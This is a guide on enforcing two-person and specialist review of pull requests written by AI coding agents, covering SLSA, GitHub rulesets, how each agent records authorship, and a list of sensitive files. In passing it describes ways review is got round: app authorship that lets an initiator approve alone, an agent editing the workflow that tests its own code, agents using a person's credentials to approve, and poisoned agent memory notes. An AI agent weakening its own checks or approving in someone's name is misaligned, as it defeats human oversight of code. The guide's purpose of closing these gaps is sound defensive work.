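# Multi-person review and escalation rules for code written by AI agents

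## What is multi-person review of agent code, and why enforce it automatically?

Multi-person review of agent code requires at least two people to approve a change that a coding agent wrote before it enters production software, the version that an organisation's customers or staff use. A coding agent is an AI system that edits a project's files and proposes changes with little step-by-step direction. An organisation can strengthen the review by listing the kinds of change that also need a specialist's approval, such as edits to login code or the addition of outside software, and by setting the platform that hosts its code to block any change that lacks the required approvals. Programmers reviewed one another's code long before agents existed, but agents have changed who writes the code and how much of it there is to review.

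### One change, from request to merge

Suppose that a developer at an online shop wants customers to stay signed in for thirty days instead of one. She types the request in ordinary English to a coding agent, and so becomes the initiator of the change. (Someone who sets up an automation that starts agents on a schedule is the initiator of whatever those agents produce.)

The shop keeps its source code in a repository, which stores the files and a history of every change to them. The software that customers get is built from one line of that history, the main branch. The agent creates its own branch, a parallel line of history, so that its edits don't change the main branch or affect anyone else. It records its work there in commits, which are saved sets of edits with short descriptions. Copilot, the agent of the code hosting platform GitHub, works this way. According to BTW Media's *githubs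 ai value is measured at the accepted pull request*, it can work in the background on a branch, run tests and linters (programs that look for stylistic slips and common errors), and then open a pull request.

The diff lists the lines that the agent removed and added on its branch, compared with the main branch. Here it covers three files. One issues the token that keeps a customer signed in, another holds tests, and the third is the manifest, which lists the outside packages that the shop's software directly depends on. The manifest has a new line because the agent chose to install a package for long-lived sessions. The developer did not ask for a package and may not notice the addition.

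A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch's changes into the main branch. It shows the diff on its own page, along with comments and test results. If an agent wrote most of the changes, it is an agent pull request. Opening a pull request starts continuous integration (CI), which Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes as the automatic building and testing of changes before a project accepts them. Each CI program reports a pass or a fail, which developers call a status check. Security scanners also run at this stage, and often earlier. Since October 2025, GitHub's agent has scanned its own code for vulnerabilities, compared new packages with a database of security advisories, and searched for exposed keys and tokens, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026). If a scan flags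 something, the agent attempts a fix and describes it in the pull request summary.

Then a person reads the diff. The reviewer can comment, ask for changes or record an approval, which counts toward the number of approvals the organisation requires. Once the pull request has enough approvals and its checks pass, somebody merges it, which combines the agent's branch with the main branch. The next release delivers the new code to customers. If a reviewer catches a mistake in the sign-in code before the merge, the shop loses only the time it takes to fix it. If the mistake reaches customers, they all get thirty-day sessions, and someone who steals a customer's laptop could get into that customer's account.

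### What an organisation has to decide

An organization first has to set the minimum number of people who must agree to a change. A common form is two-party review, which requires two trusted people to agree before the change enters a protected branch.

It also has to decide which kinds of changes need more than the minimum, and to identify each kind with an escalation trigger, a property of the change that a program can test. "Any file in the folder that handles sign-in" and "any new line in the manifest" are precise enough to test, but "security-sensitive code" is too vague.

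The remaining step is enforcement, in which the hosting platform blocks the merge until the pull request meets the conditions. GitHub does this with a branch ruleset, a set of conditions that must be met before anyone can update a chosen branch. For the thirty-day session, the ruleset might require two approvals, one of them from the security team because the diff touches the sign-in file, and a review of the new package by whoever vets dependencies.

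### A policy that asks and a rule that blocks

Putting the same requirements in the staff handbook would work only if the initiator remembered to ask the security team to review authentication changes, noticed that the agent had edited the sign-in file, recognised a longer session as a security matter and was willing to wait for an answer. Initiators are much less likely to notice an edit when an agent makes it. A developer who edits the sign-in file by hand knows she has done so, but one who asked for a convenience feature and read the agent's summary may not realise the file has changed. A ruleset doesn't depend on the initiator doing any of this, because the platform compares the changed files with the list of protected paths and, if any match, disables the merge button until a member of the security team approves.

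Organisations have nonetheless commonly responded with written policies. More than 80% of organisations in a Flux survey, reported by Help Net Security, had changed their development or release processes, most often by updating their AI use policies. Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers (the people who decide what a project merges). About a third of projects had a formal policy that allows AI-assisted contributions, and one in ten banned them. The formal policies mainly require contributors to say when they have used AI and hold them responsible for checking what they submit. Yet about one in five contributors never mention that AI was involved, and about a quarter of maintainers have no check in place.

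Six in ten contributors in the same survey said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. These answers are self-reported, and the other four in ten did not claim to do as much. Companies have more control over their staff than open-source projects have over volunteers, so the survey's rates may not hold in companies. But in either setting, a review that starts only when the author declares AI use will not start if the author forgets to declare it.

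An instruction to the agent is a written policy too. GitHub's guide to governing agents in large organisations includes a sample instruction file that tells agents not to modify CI files without explicit approval. The guide also recommends rulesets that require independent review, including rulesets that hold changes to the agents' own instruction files until a human reviews them. It advises against exempting agent pull requests from checks that other contributions must pass. GitHub has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells both the agent and the rulesets, but combining instructions with rulesets is sound, since instructions affect what the agent proposes and rulesets limit what can merge.

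Blocking the merge has drawbacks. A ruleset catches only the changes that an administrator thought to describe, and it delays harmless edits to protected files as well as dangerous ones. It can confirm that a colleague approved the change, but not that they read the diff. Reviewers therefore still need written guidance on what to look for.

### Why agents strain ordinary review

In ordinary review, a developer might spend a day on a change that a colleague could read in half an hour, so one colleague could keep up. GitHub's 2026 guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a developer who starts a dozen agent sessions before lunch, and its checklist allots about ten minutes to each pull request. If every session yields one pull request, a single reviewer needs two hours to get through them. Requiring two approvals from colleagues raises the total to four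 hours of other people's time for one morning's requests. This is a good reason to use triggers that add reviewers only to changes that warrant them, instead of raising the minimum for every change.

GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), published on 28 October 2026, gives figures for the whole platform. The share of pull requests that began with an agent's first draft rose from 17% in March 2026 to more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times the March number. The *Octoverse* totals generally include both public and private repositories. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) adds that GitHub counts first drafts, not lines of code, and calls detected use a floor because it can count only the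 agents it detects.

These figures imply a total of about 108 million pull requests in March and somewhat under 275 million in September. Pull requests without a detected agent therefore seem to have grown too, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, though some of that growth may be agent work that GitHub could not recognise. Either way, reviewers had far more to read in September than in March.

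Agent pull requests are also more likely to change more than one file. About 87% do, compared with 79% of other pull requests, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of the report. They are also now more likely to merge within two weeks. In February 2026, 83% of pull requests with agent involvement did so, compared with about 86% of those without. By September the agent figure had risen to 90%, while the other had stayed at about 86%. Better agents could explain the rise, but so could easier tasks or less careful review. The published figures can't show which explanation is right because, as EconoTimes points out, they count activity and do not assess the quality of the software.

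When ArmorCode, a security vendor, asked 200 senior security and technology leaders to name their biggest problem in software security, 40% picked the amount of AI-written code awaiting human review, Help Net Security reported in December 2026. ArmorCode has an interest in that answer, but the Linux Foundation's respondents describe a similar problem. Maintainers of projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that close to a third of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated, and they now worry more about burnout than about the code.

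Agent code is hard to review partly because of its volume and partly because of missing context. When a person writes a change, they have a reason for each line, and the reviewer can ask for it. An initiator who accepts an agent's draft may know why they requested the change but not why each line is there. The agent also lacks any knowledge that the team never wrote into the repository, and GitHub's guide for reviewers mentions past incidents and operational constraints as examples. The guide also warns of code that compiles and passes every test but is still wrong, for instance because it omits a permission check on a path that no test exercises. At the online shop, the agent might lengthen the session without ending old sessions when a customer changes her password. The team adopted that precaution after an incident two years ago but recorded it somewhere the agent never looked.

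The same guide cites a January 2026 study, *More Code, Less Reuse*, which found more redundancy and more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) per change in agent-generated code. Reviewers nevertheless felt better about approving it. If the initiator has not read the diff, an organisation that still requires only one approval has one human reader, the reviewer, where it used to have two.

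It is harder to say how much this matters for faults in production. Help Net Security reports that New Relic, which sells monitoring software, attributed almost twice as many critical production faults to AI-generated code as to code that engineers wrote and their peers reviewed. Because the human code had been peer reviewed, some of the gap may come from the review and not from who wrote the code.

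Many organisations use automated reviewers to handle the volume of code. Copilot code review, an AI system that comments on pull requests, accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. BTW Media dates that share to March 2026. Use of the system had grown tenfold since its launch in April 2025, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. According to @IT, use of AI-assisted code review rose by more than 90% over the year covered by GitHub's Octoverse report.

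The one-in-five share describes who reviews code, not who wrote it, so comparing it with the 40% doesn't show how much agent work is reviewed. An automated review may also go unread. GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users* (2026) announces a change that lets administrators distinguish developers who interact with Copilot's reviews from those who receive them automatically and never engage with them.

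### Three aims that a second person can serve

People call for a second reviewer for different reasons, and a rule can serve one purpose while failing another. The most familiar purpose is catching mistakes. For example, a colleague who remembers an incident from two years ago may notice that old sessions stay active after a password change. Catching mistakes depends on the reviewer's knowledge, attention and time, so a rule with this purpose should be judged by whether reviewers find faults they would otherwise have missed.

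A second person can also stop one person, or one compromised account, from acting alone. For this purpose, the reviewer's independence matters more than their skill. If the same account can direct an agent and approve its work, a disgruntled employee or an intruder who has taken over the account can change production software alone. Agents increase the risk because one account can set many of them to work across many repositories. GitHub's governance guide advises organisations to monitor agent sessions per user per day, partly to detect compromised accounts. Monitoring may reveal the problem only after a merge, whereas a ruleset that requires approval from a different person blocks the merge until that person approves.

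Accountability matters after a failure. If the longer sessions lead to a wave of account thefts, the shop will need to know who asked for the change, who approved it and which agent session produced it. GitHub describes the person who triggered the agent as "the first-line reviewer and co-author" and says the approver shares responsibility for the merged result. Its audit logs have fields that identify an agent's actions and link them to a session. Being named on the record may make a reviewer more careful, but adding a third or fourth reviewer could have the opposite effect if each assumes that another has read the diff.

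A review can serve one of these aims without serving the others. A security expert who spots a flaw while glancing at a colleague's screen leaves no record and would not have blocked an intruder. A new hire who barely understands the sign-in code will find few faults in it, but an intruder with a single stolen account would still need his approval. A manager who approves changes without reading them provides little more than a name. The initiator may well catch faults by reading the agent's work carefully, but her own approval is no barrier against her or whoever controls her account.

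## Who counts as the second person when an agent wrote the code?

At the online shop, a developer asked for the thirty-day session and an agent wrote it. If a colleague approves the pull request, two people have agreed to it, but if the developer approves it herself, only one has, even though the page may show the agent as author and her as approver. Hosting platforms compare accounts, so whether they accept her approval depends on which account opened the pull request.

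### The two-party rule in SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for protecting software against tampering while people write, build and distribute it. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025, introduced a source track with four levels for how an organisation manages its code. Level 1 requires a version control system, level 2 adds a reliable history of who changed what, level 3 adds controls that the hosting platform enforces, and level 4 adds two-party review.

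At level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires agreement from two different trusted persons, meaning humans whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. They can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. The second combination suits a patch from an outside volunteer, who may propose changes and comment but whose approval doesn't count.

Approval has to cover the final revision, including any changes the author makes during review. This matters more with agents, because an agent can answer a reviewer's comment with new commits within minutes, after a colleague has approved the earlier version. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes a setting, dismissal of stale reviews, that cancels an existing approval when a new commit modifies code.

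Approval also applies only to the branch it was given for. An agent that copies a reviewed fix from the main branch to an older release branch needs a new review there, although SLSA allows exceptions for well-understood automatic merges, such as cutting a new release branch. Reviewers must see clearly what the change will do, and they should review at least its security-relevant properties.

The SLSA community had earlier deferred two-party review because it couldn't agree on whether to include it, according to a post written during drafting in April (SLSA, 2025). The drafters brought it back because they judged it the strongest available control against many of the ways someone might tamper with source code. They put it at Level 4, the highest level, because a project with one maintainer can't meet it, while companies often adopt it early. Adding a coding agent doesn't help a lone maintainer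 meet the requirement, because the agent is not a second human.

### Can a coding agent be a trusted robot?

SLSA has a separate role for machines, called the trusted robot. This is automation that the organisation has authorised to act in explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity and codebase no one can influence alone. The organisation may grant it a standing exception, such as permission to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. The specification's examples are Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing newer versions of the packages a project uses, and bots that move code between repositories.

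A trusted robot does not count as a trusted person, so it cannot supply one of the two agreements on somebody else's change. The exception exempts the robot's own changes from needing two agreements. Giving a coding agent this role would therefore only let its changes merge with fewer human readers.

A general coding agent easily meets the first part of the definition, because an administrator can authorise it. The requirement for "explicitly defined contexts" is harder to meet. Dependabot does one kind of job, but the shop's agent will edit a sign-in page, a test or a manifest depending on what somebody asks for.

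The ban on unilateral influence is harder to apply, because SLSA doesn't specify whether an agent's instructions are part of its codebase. On a narrow reading, the codebase is only the program and the model, which belong to the vendor and which no single employee of the shop can alter. But the initiator alone writes the prompt, which determines what the agent writes. Files in the repository can also steer the agent. According to Anthropic's *Configure GitHub access*, its agent Claude copies a repository and then loads the instruction files it finds there.

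Standing automations are no better suited to be the second person. According to GitHub's *About Copilot automations*, anyone with write access to a repository can create one, and GitHub stores it outside the repository, so changes to it don't go through a pull request. Even administrators can't see another user's automation, although they can see the sessions it starts, including the prompt. One employee can therefore change what an automation does without anyone else's agreement. Some agents also carry information from one run to the next. Cursor's *Automations*, the code editor's guide to background agents, warns that untrusted input can leave misleading or malicious notes that affect later runs.

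So a general coding agent doesn't serve the purpose of the definition, even if it satisfies the narrow reading. A tightly limited automation could come closer, but it would need its own service account, a short list of permitted files, no text from outsiders in its input, and a fixed prompt kept in a file that itself requires two-party review. An organisation that builds all this for a routine task, such as regenerating documentation, could make a reasonable case for an exception, but it couldn't make that case for the thirty-day session.

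### Whose name is on the pull request

Suppose the shop's main branch requires one approval. The table compares three ways the agent might open the pull request on GitHub. "Must have looked" means only that a human had to record an approval. The table leaves out approvals from AI reviewers. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) says an organisation can let these count, but they are off by default.

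| Account the agent uses | Recorded author | Does the initiator's approval count? | Humans who must have looked | Approvals needed for two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own account | The developer | No | One colleague | One |
| GitHub's Copilot identity | Copilot, with the developer credited | No | One colleague | One |
| A separate app account | The app | Yes | One, possibly the initiator | Two |

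The first row follows from GitHub's general rule that authors can't approve their own pull requests. The second depends on a special rule for Copilot. The third is an inference from the general rule. The initiator is not the recorded author, so the rule doesn't stop her from approving, provided she has the access required for her approval to count.

In the third row, a repository can meet its approval requirement with only one person involved, even if nobody misuses anything. The developer asks for a change, receives a pull request from the app, then reads and approves it as she would a colleague's work.

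GitHub Actions, which runs scripts on events such as a new pull request, had already raised the same problem. It could submit approvals, so a user could have a script approve code that no other person had seen. GitHub (2022) added a setting that stops those approvals from counting. At the time, they still counted by default to avoid breaking existing scripts, so administrators had to change the setting themselves.

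### How GitHub treats Copilot's initiator

GitHub treats the person who asks its Copilot agent for a pull request much like the author. According to its guidance on the agent's risks, GitHub prevents this person from approving the pull request to keep the required-approvals rule meaningful. The agent also can't approve or merge its own pull requests, or mark them as ready for review.

GitHub's pages word the rule differently, but under each version the initiator can't satisfy the approval requirement and another person must. *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, written while the agent was in public preview, says that an initiator who assigned the issue to Copilot can't approve the pull request at all. A later version says that the initiator can approve, but that the approval won't count toward the required number. *Review output from Copilot* says only that "your approval" of a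 Copilot pull request won't count. Taken literally, that would exclude every reviewer, but the page addresses the person Copilot asks for a review after finishing the task, so "your" most sensibly refers to the initiator.

The rule works only where the repository requires approvals. If it requires none, the initiator can merge without a colleague's approval.

When a scheduled Copilot job opens a pull request, GitHub also attributes it to the person who created the automation, and that person can't approve it. This keeps two people involved, but the creator may have written the prompt months earlier and may not know that the job ran. The colleague who approves the pull request could well be the first person to see the code.

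GitHub has gradually made it easier to see who initiated an agent's work. Copilot is the author of each commit, with the initiator as co-author, and the commit message links to the log of the agent's session. Since June 2026, a search for a user's pull requests has included those that Copilot opened for that user, and a new dashboard lists the author as the user "with Copilot" (GitHub, *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*, 2026). GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) announced the same attribution in release notes. None of this changes the approval count, but it lets an investigator find the responsible person without reconstructing a chat history.

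### Other agents and their accounts

GitHub's *About third-party coding agents* says that Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, which run inside GitHub through their own apps, are subject to the same protections and limitations as Copilot. That suggests the initiator rule applies to them too, but the page doesn't say so. To find out, an administrator can have a colleague start a harmless pull request with each agent and then approve it, and check whether that approval satisfies the merge requirement.

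Claude also takes requests outside GitHub's own menu, and where someone makes the request affects who appears as the pull request's author. Claude Tag, a beta product that runs in the chat program Slack, uses its own accounts in shared channels. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, a pull request shows the Claude app as its author if someone asked for it in a channel, and shows the person who asked if they did so in a direct message. Claude Code in Slack, a separate product, always opens pull requests under the requester's account. Anthropic acknowledges that the two products can look identical to the user.

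At the shop, who has to approve the change depends on where the developer asks for it. If she asks for the thirty-day session in a direct message, she is the author and a colleague has to approve. If she posts the same request in the team channel, the app is the author and, by GitHub's general rule, her own approval would be enough. According to Anthropic's *Work with GitHub*, a requested change comes back as a draft in the requester's review queue, which encourages her to approve it herself. Anthropic makes the app the author in channels so that everyone there gets the same capabilities, the security team can audit one service account, and each pull request links to the conversation that produced it. But a repository that accepts pull requests authored by the app needs a second approval.

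The guide for Devin, a coding agent made by the company Cognition, leaves the choice to an administrator. A setting called "Open PRs as" has three values:

- "Devin" always makes the agent the author.
- "User" makes the initiator the author if she has linked her GitHub account, and otherwise falls back to Devin without an error.
- "User only" refuses to open the pull request if she hasn't linked an account, although automations and service users still fall back to Devin.

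"User only" is the best of these for a branch that requires one approval, because a developer who forgot to link her account gets an error instead of a pull request she can approve alone. Pull requests opened under its exception for automations still need a second approval. Another Devin setting lets the agent open a pull request as anyone who took part in the session, which could leave the person who started the work free to approve it. An organisation that relies on one approval should keep that setting off.

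Devin also lets users choose whose name goes on each commit, from "Devin only" to "You only", and enterprise administrators can enforce one choice for everyone. The commit author is recorded separately from the pull request author, and GitHub's ban on approving one's own work applies to the pull request author. "You only" leaves the agent out of the commit record, which makes it harder to find out later how the code was written and to identify agent work so that stricter rules can be applied to it.

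Cursor automations that run as their creator open pull requests from the creator's GitHub account, and those that run as a service account open them as "cursor". But one user found that a private automation was opening them as "cursor". In the support thread, *Cursor automation create pr as "cursor" instead of as user*, the company explained that the pull request's author depended on whether the user had linked a personal GitHub account, and conceded that its documentation was misleading. Cursor may have changed this since, but the thread is a good reason to test each agent rather than rely on its manual.

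GitLab, a rival hosting platform, solved the problem in its own design. GitLab's *Composite identity*, written for users, explains that its agents use a token that identifies both the service account that does the work and the human who asked for it. GitLab's *Composite Identity*, written for its own programmers, requires the author of a merge request, GitLab's term for a pull request, to be the human rather than the service account. GitLab stops people from approving their own merge requests by default, and the human who asked for the work could get round that check if the service account were the author. The token still marks the actions as an agent's, so GitLab keeps that human out of the approval count without hiding the agent. Scheduled automations have no human user in the token, so the case for requiring two human reviewers there is strong.

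### How many approvals to require

SLSA's two combinations solve this problem. If the platform treats the initiator as the author, she can count as the uploader, and one other trusted person must approve the code. If the platform treats an app as the author, no human is the uploader, so the organisation needs two human reviewers, one of whom may be the initiator. When she is, both arrangements involve two people, but the second has an advantage because she must record her agreement to the finished code as well as to the request.

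Charlie Labs, which sells a coding agent, recommends a ruleset that requires one approval from an all-human team. This meets the company's aim of ensuring that a human approves every merge, but it doesn't ensure that a second person reviews the code. If an app opened the pull request and the initiator belongs to the team, her approval alone satisfies the rule. Requiring two approvals from the team fixes this.

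A branch usually receives work from several sources, and raising the number of required approvals affects all of it. If two approvals are required, a developer needs two colleagues to approve a change she typed by hand, and also one she had Copilot make. A team could avoid the extra reviews by keeping the requirement at one approval and making every agent open pull requests in the initiator's name or through Copilot. If it can reliably identify agent pull requests, it could instead require two approvals only for those. A busy team will probably prefer the first option.

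Even when the developer is recorded as the author, the agent should not get all her access. Charlie Labs points out that GitHub can't distinguish an agent using a person's account or token from that person. An agent with her full credentials could approve other people's pull requests in her name, and GitHub would count the approvals as human. The company advises protecting human credentials, keeping agents out of the reviewing team and denying them administrator or bypass rights. An agent that needs to open pull requests as a user should get a credential that permits little else.

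A reviewer can also become a second initiator. If a colleague tells the agent to rewrite its session code and then approves the result, he is approving code he asked for. GitHub's guidance on Copilot describes a bar on approval by the person who asked for the pull request, but doesn't mention people who later ask for changes to it. The overlap hardly matters for small corrections, but a third person should approve a substantial rewrite of the sign-in code. Requiring two approvals on those files ensures this without anyone having to remember.

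### Has an initiator agreed to a diff she never read?

The one-approval arrangement relies on the initiator agreeing to the change she requested. When an agent wrote the code, she may have typed only one sentence, and SLSA doesn't specify whether that is enough to count as agreement.

There is a reasonable argument for treating the person who started the agent as the author of its code. That person caused the change, has the authority to propose it and will answer for it. Some large open-source projects already assign responsibility this way, so the initiator can't blame the agent. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* quotes Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, as saying that "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable". It also quotes a rule from the Linux kernel, the core of that system, that AI agents must not add the line by which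 a contributor certifies the right to submit code.

A person can be accountable for a change without having agreed to it, though. SLSA's rule applies to the final revision, but the initiator made her request before any revision existed. If the shop's developer hasn't opened the diff, it is hard to say that she agreed to install the package the agent added.

An unread diff weakens a second-person rule meant to catch mistakes or code that somebody planted by manipulating the agent's input. It does little harm to a rule meant to stop anyone from acting alone, because the initiator still needs a colleague's approval.

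The strict reading is the better policy for authentication code and new packages, where one overlooked line can do serious harm. A team can apply it by giving the initiator a specific step to take after the agent finishes. Copilot can't mark its own draft as ready for review, so the team can ask the initiator to do that herself as a statement that she has read the diff. Where an app is the author, her recorded approval can serve the same purpose. Neither action proves that she read the diff, but both happen after the code is written and record her name and the time.

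### What compliance standards ask for

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Under requirement 6.2.3.1 of version 4.0.1 (2024), if a business manually reviews its own software's code before release, the reviewer must be someone other than the original author and must know review techniques and secure coding. Management must also approve the change before release.

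That wording leaves a loophole when an agent wrote the code. If the agent counts as the author, the initiator is someone else and could be the reviewer. That would defeat the purpose of an independent review, and a business would find it awkward to defend to an assessor. Treating the initiator as the author avoids this problem and requires no change on a platform that already does so.

NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls for federal systems, is more general. Control AC-5 in Revision 5 requires an organisation to identify which duties must be split between different people and to set access rights accordingly. The organisation decides whether writing and approving code are among those duties. An optional enhancement, CM-5(4), comes closer to two-party review. It requires dual authorisation, in which two qualified people must approve changes to the parts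 of the system that the organisation selects. The international standard ISO/IEC 27001 also calls for conflicting duties to be separated, without prescribing a number of reviewers.

SLSA is the most exact of these about who may be the second person, so a branch that meets its rule will have much of the independence the others require, though it won't meet all their conditions. An approval on a pull request records an account and a time. A business subject to PCI DSS would still need separate evidence that the reviewer had the right training and that management approved the release.

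## Which file changes should call in a specialist reviewer?

Two people may approve a change to session tokens when neither knows how the tokens work. An escalation trigger can bring in someone who does. Research on agents' security work gives some guidance on which changes need a specialist, although much of it covers open-source projects in 2025.

### How maintainers treated agents' security work

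AIDev is a public dataset of agent pull requests on GitHub. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used its curated part, which holds 33,596 pull requests by five agents in 2,807 repositories with at least 100 stars. They searched titles and descriptions for words such as "auth", "token" and "injection" and found 2,598 candidates. Two of the researchers read them, and the team kept the 1,293 whose main purpose was security.

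Maintainers merged 61.5% of the closed pull requests that were security-related and 77.3% of the rest. The median time to close was 3.92 hours for security-related pull requests and 0.11 hours, or less than seven minutes, for the rest.

Much of that difference comes from the mix of agents. OpenAI's Codex wrote about 65% of the pull requests in the dataset, and half of its non-security ones closed within about a minute. Going by the study's percentages, it wrote only about a fifth of the security-related ones. The gaps are smaller when each agent's security work is compared with its own other work. For security work, the median time rose from 12.87 to 18.32 hours for Copilot, from 7.68 to 23.76 for Devin and from 1.71 to 5.13 for Claude Code. The merge rate fell by 15 percentage points for Claude Code and by less than six for Copilot and Devin, but was slightly higher for Cursor and Codex.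 Description length also matters, since security made no significant difference to the merge rate among pull requests with short or medium-length descriptions.

Maintainers merged security-related pull requests from agents less often than those from people. Siddiq and colleagues found 634 security-related pull requests by people in the same repositories, and maintainers merged 79.2% of them.

Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, searched the same 33,596 pull requests with a different list of keywords. They found 1,047 candidates, used Google's Gemini model to assess each one from its title and description, and kept 675. Maintainers had merged 52.4% of these and closed 32.4% without merging, and 15.1% were still open. Excluding the open ones, the merge rate was about 62%, almost exactly what Siddiq and colleagues found. But both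 teams used the same dataset of 2025 agents, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The second study provides less evidence about review times. Its pull requests closed after a median of 0.90 days when their commit messages explained both what had changed and why, and 1.48 days otherwise. Rejections are also weak evidence about the code, because maintainers gave no reason for 38.8% of them and another 12.3% followed a period of inactivity.

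The weaknesses Rabbi and colleagues found in the code itself are more useful for choosing triggers. The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness, on each repository before and after the agent's change. New findings appeared in 104 of the 675 pull requests (15.4%). Of the 853 findings, 36.2% were inefficient text-matching patterns, which an attacker can exploit to stall a server. The next most common were operating-system command injection (13.0%), which lets outside input run commands on the server, and path traversal (10.3%), which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. Passwords or keys written directly into the code made up 5.7%.

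The number of findings exaggerates how widespread inefficient patterns were, because 289 of the 306 were in rejected Copilot pull requests, and only about 15 of those pull requests had any finding. Path traversal was more widespread, and at least 57 of its 87 findings were in merged code. The study's figures for each agent imply that about 14% of merged pull requests had a new finding, as did about 13% of rejected ones. Some alerts will have been false, and reviewers may have rightly dismissed them, but these figures show no sign that ordinary review filtered these weaknesses out.

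The study says little about authentication, because its keyword list has no entry for "authentication", "login", "password" or "token".

### Authentication and authorisation flaws in recent tests

Authentication establishes who a user is, and authorisation determines what that user may do. Security specialists call a failure of authorisation broken access control. According to *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026), it has headed the OWASP Top 10, a widely used ranking of web application risks, since 2021.

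DryRun Security, which sells a code review agent, had three coding agents build two applications through a series of pull requests and scanned each pull request with its own product. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (March 2026) reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests had at least one vulnerability. All three agents produced broken access control in both applications, mostly by letting people who had not logged in perform destructive or sensitive operations. The riskiest task for every agent was adding player login and saved games to a browser game. No human team built the same applications for comparison.

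The security company Tenzai gave five agents the same three applications to build and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 results, according to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*. None of the applications had an exploitable SQL injection, in which a user's input alters a database command. Faulty authorisation in the programs' interfaces was one of the most common problems, and the agents had almost never attempted the security controls that Tenzai looked for. By contrast, Semgrep raised 17 SQL injection alerts in the study by Rabbi and colleagues, who had not tested whether an attacker could exploit them.

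Software in public use shows a similar pattern. Deng, Fan and Meng audited 200 randomly chosen web applications for *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026). Almost all of the code came from Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from a written request. AI auditors proposed vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers checked them and confirmed 1,186. The main groups were broken access control, injection and authentication failures, and 91% of the applications had at least one confirmed vulnerability. These applications probably had little human review, so a company that reviews its code should expect a lower rate.

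A smaller test, *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026), had a different result. Of its 75 confirmed findings, 48 concerned insecure configuration, 11 broken access control and 6 authentication. The way the researchers packaged the applications inflated the configuration count, but the result is still a reason to extend specialist review to configuration as well as the code that handles sign-in.

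### A list of sensitive files

Whether changes to a file need a specialist reviewer depends mainly on how much harm a fault in it could cause. Agents' known weaknesses are a secondary reason, since a fault in cryptography is serious even if agents rarely make one.

| What the change affects | Where to look | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Sign-in, password reset and account recovery code | Let someone into another customer's account |
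| Sessions and tokens | Session settings, and code that issues or checks tokens | Keep a stolen session alive or accept a forged token |
| Permission checks | Access policies, role definitions, shared checking code | Let one customer read or delete another's data |
| Cryptography | Password hashing, encryption and signature code | Make stored passwords recoverable or private data readable |
| Secrets | Environment files, configuration templates, code that loads keys | Expose a key to a database or payment account |
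| Build workflows | CI files and release scripts | Skip safety checks or release altered software |
| Infrastructure definitions | Container files, and files that set up servers and networks | Expose a private database to the internet |
| Database migrations | Scripts that change tables or access rules | Destroy records or remove limits on who can read them |
| Agent instructions and tools | Instruction files, skills, tool connections, setup workflows | Change what agents write or can reach in every later session |

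Some rows can go to specialists outside the security team. The people who run the servers know more about infrastructure, and a database specialist is more likely to notice that a migration will lock a busy table. The manifest and lockfile also belong on the list, but reviewers need to ask separate questions about new packages.

Changes to build workflows should get stricter review than they often do. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, studied merged pull requests from June and July 2025, some of them from AIDev. When agents changed application code and deployment files together, between 43.1% and 56.2% of the pull requests merged without outside review, in a median of under 31 minutes. Including deployment files raised the review rate from 47.5% to 53.1% in one dataset but lowered it from 52.5% to 36.2% in the other, so reviewers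 can't have consistently treated these files as a warning sign. An agent that edits both the code and the workflow that tests it can also weaken the test its own code has to pass. Requiring approval from the workflow's owner ensures that someone else checks the workflow change before it merges.

Database migrations can change access rules as well as data. Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability record for sites built with Lovable. The sites' databases had inadequate row-level security, the rules that decide which records each user may see, so anyone could read other users' data without logging in. A migration script can contain this kind of fault even when the login code is correct.

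Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to tools, and developers sometimes put working keys in MCP configuration files. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey that found 28.65 million newly leaked secrets in public GitHub repositories in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in MCP configuration files, and 2,117 of those still worked. An automatic scan suits this problem better than a human reader, but a person should still ask whether the agent needs the connection.

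GitHub warns that a single change to an instruction or MCP configuration can alter agents' behaviour across many sessions and repositories. Its list of files to protect includes AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md, SKILL.md, Copilot's own instruction files, mcp.json and the workflow that prepares Copilot's working environment. Different agents read different files, so the file patterns that trigger specialist review should cover all of these, including files for agents the team doesn't use yet.

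### Path triggers and the changes they miss

A path trigger, like the online shop's rule for its sign-in file, checks only the folder and name of each changed file, so its result is the same every time and doesn't depend on how the agent described its work.

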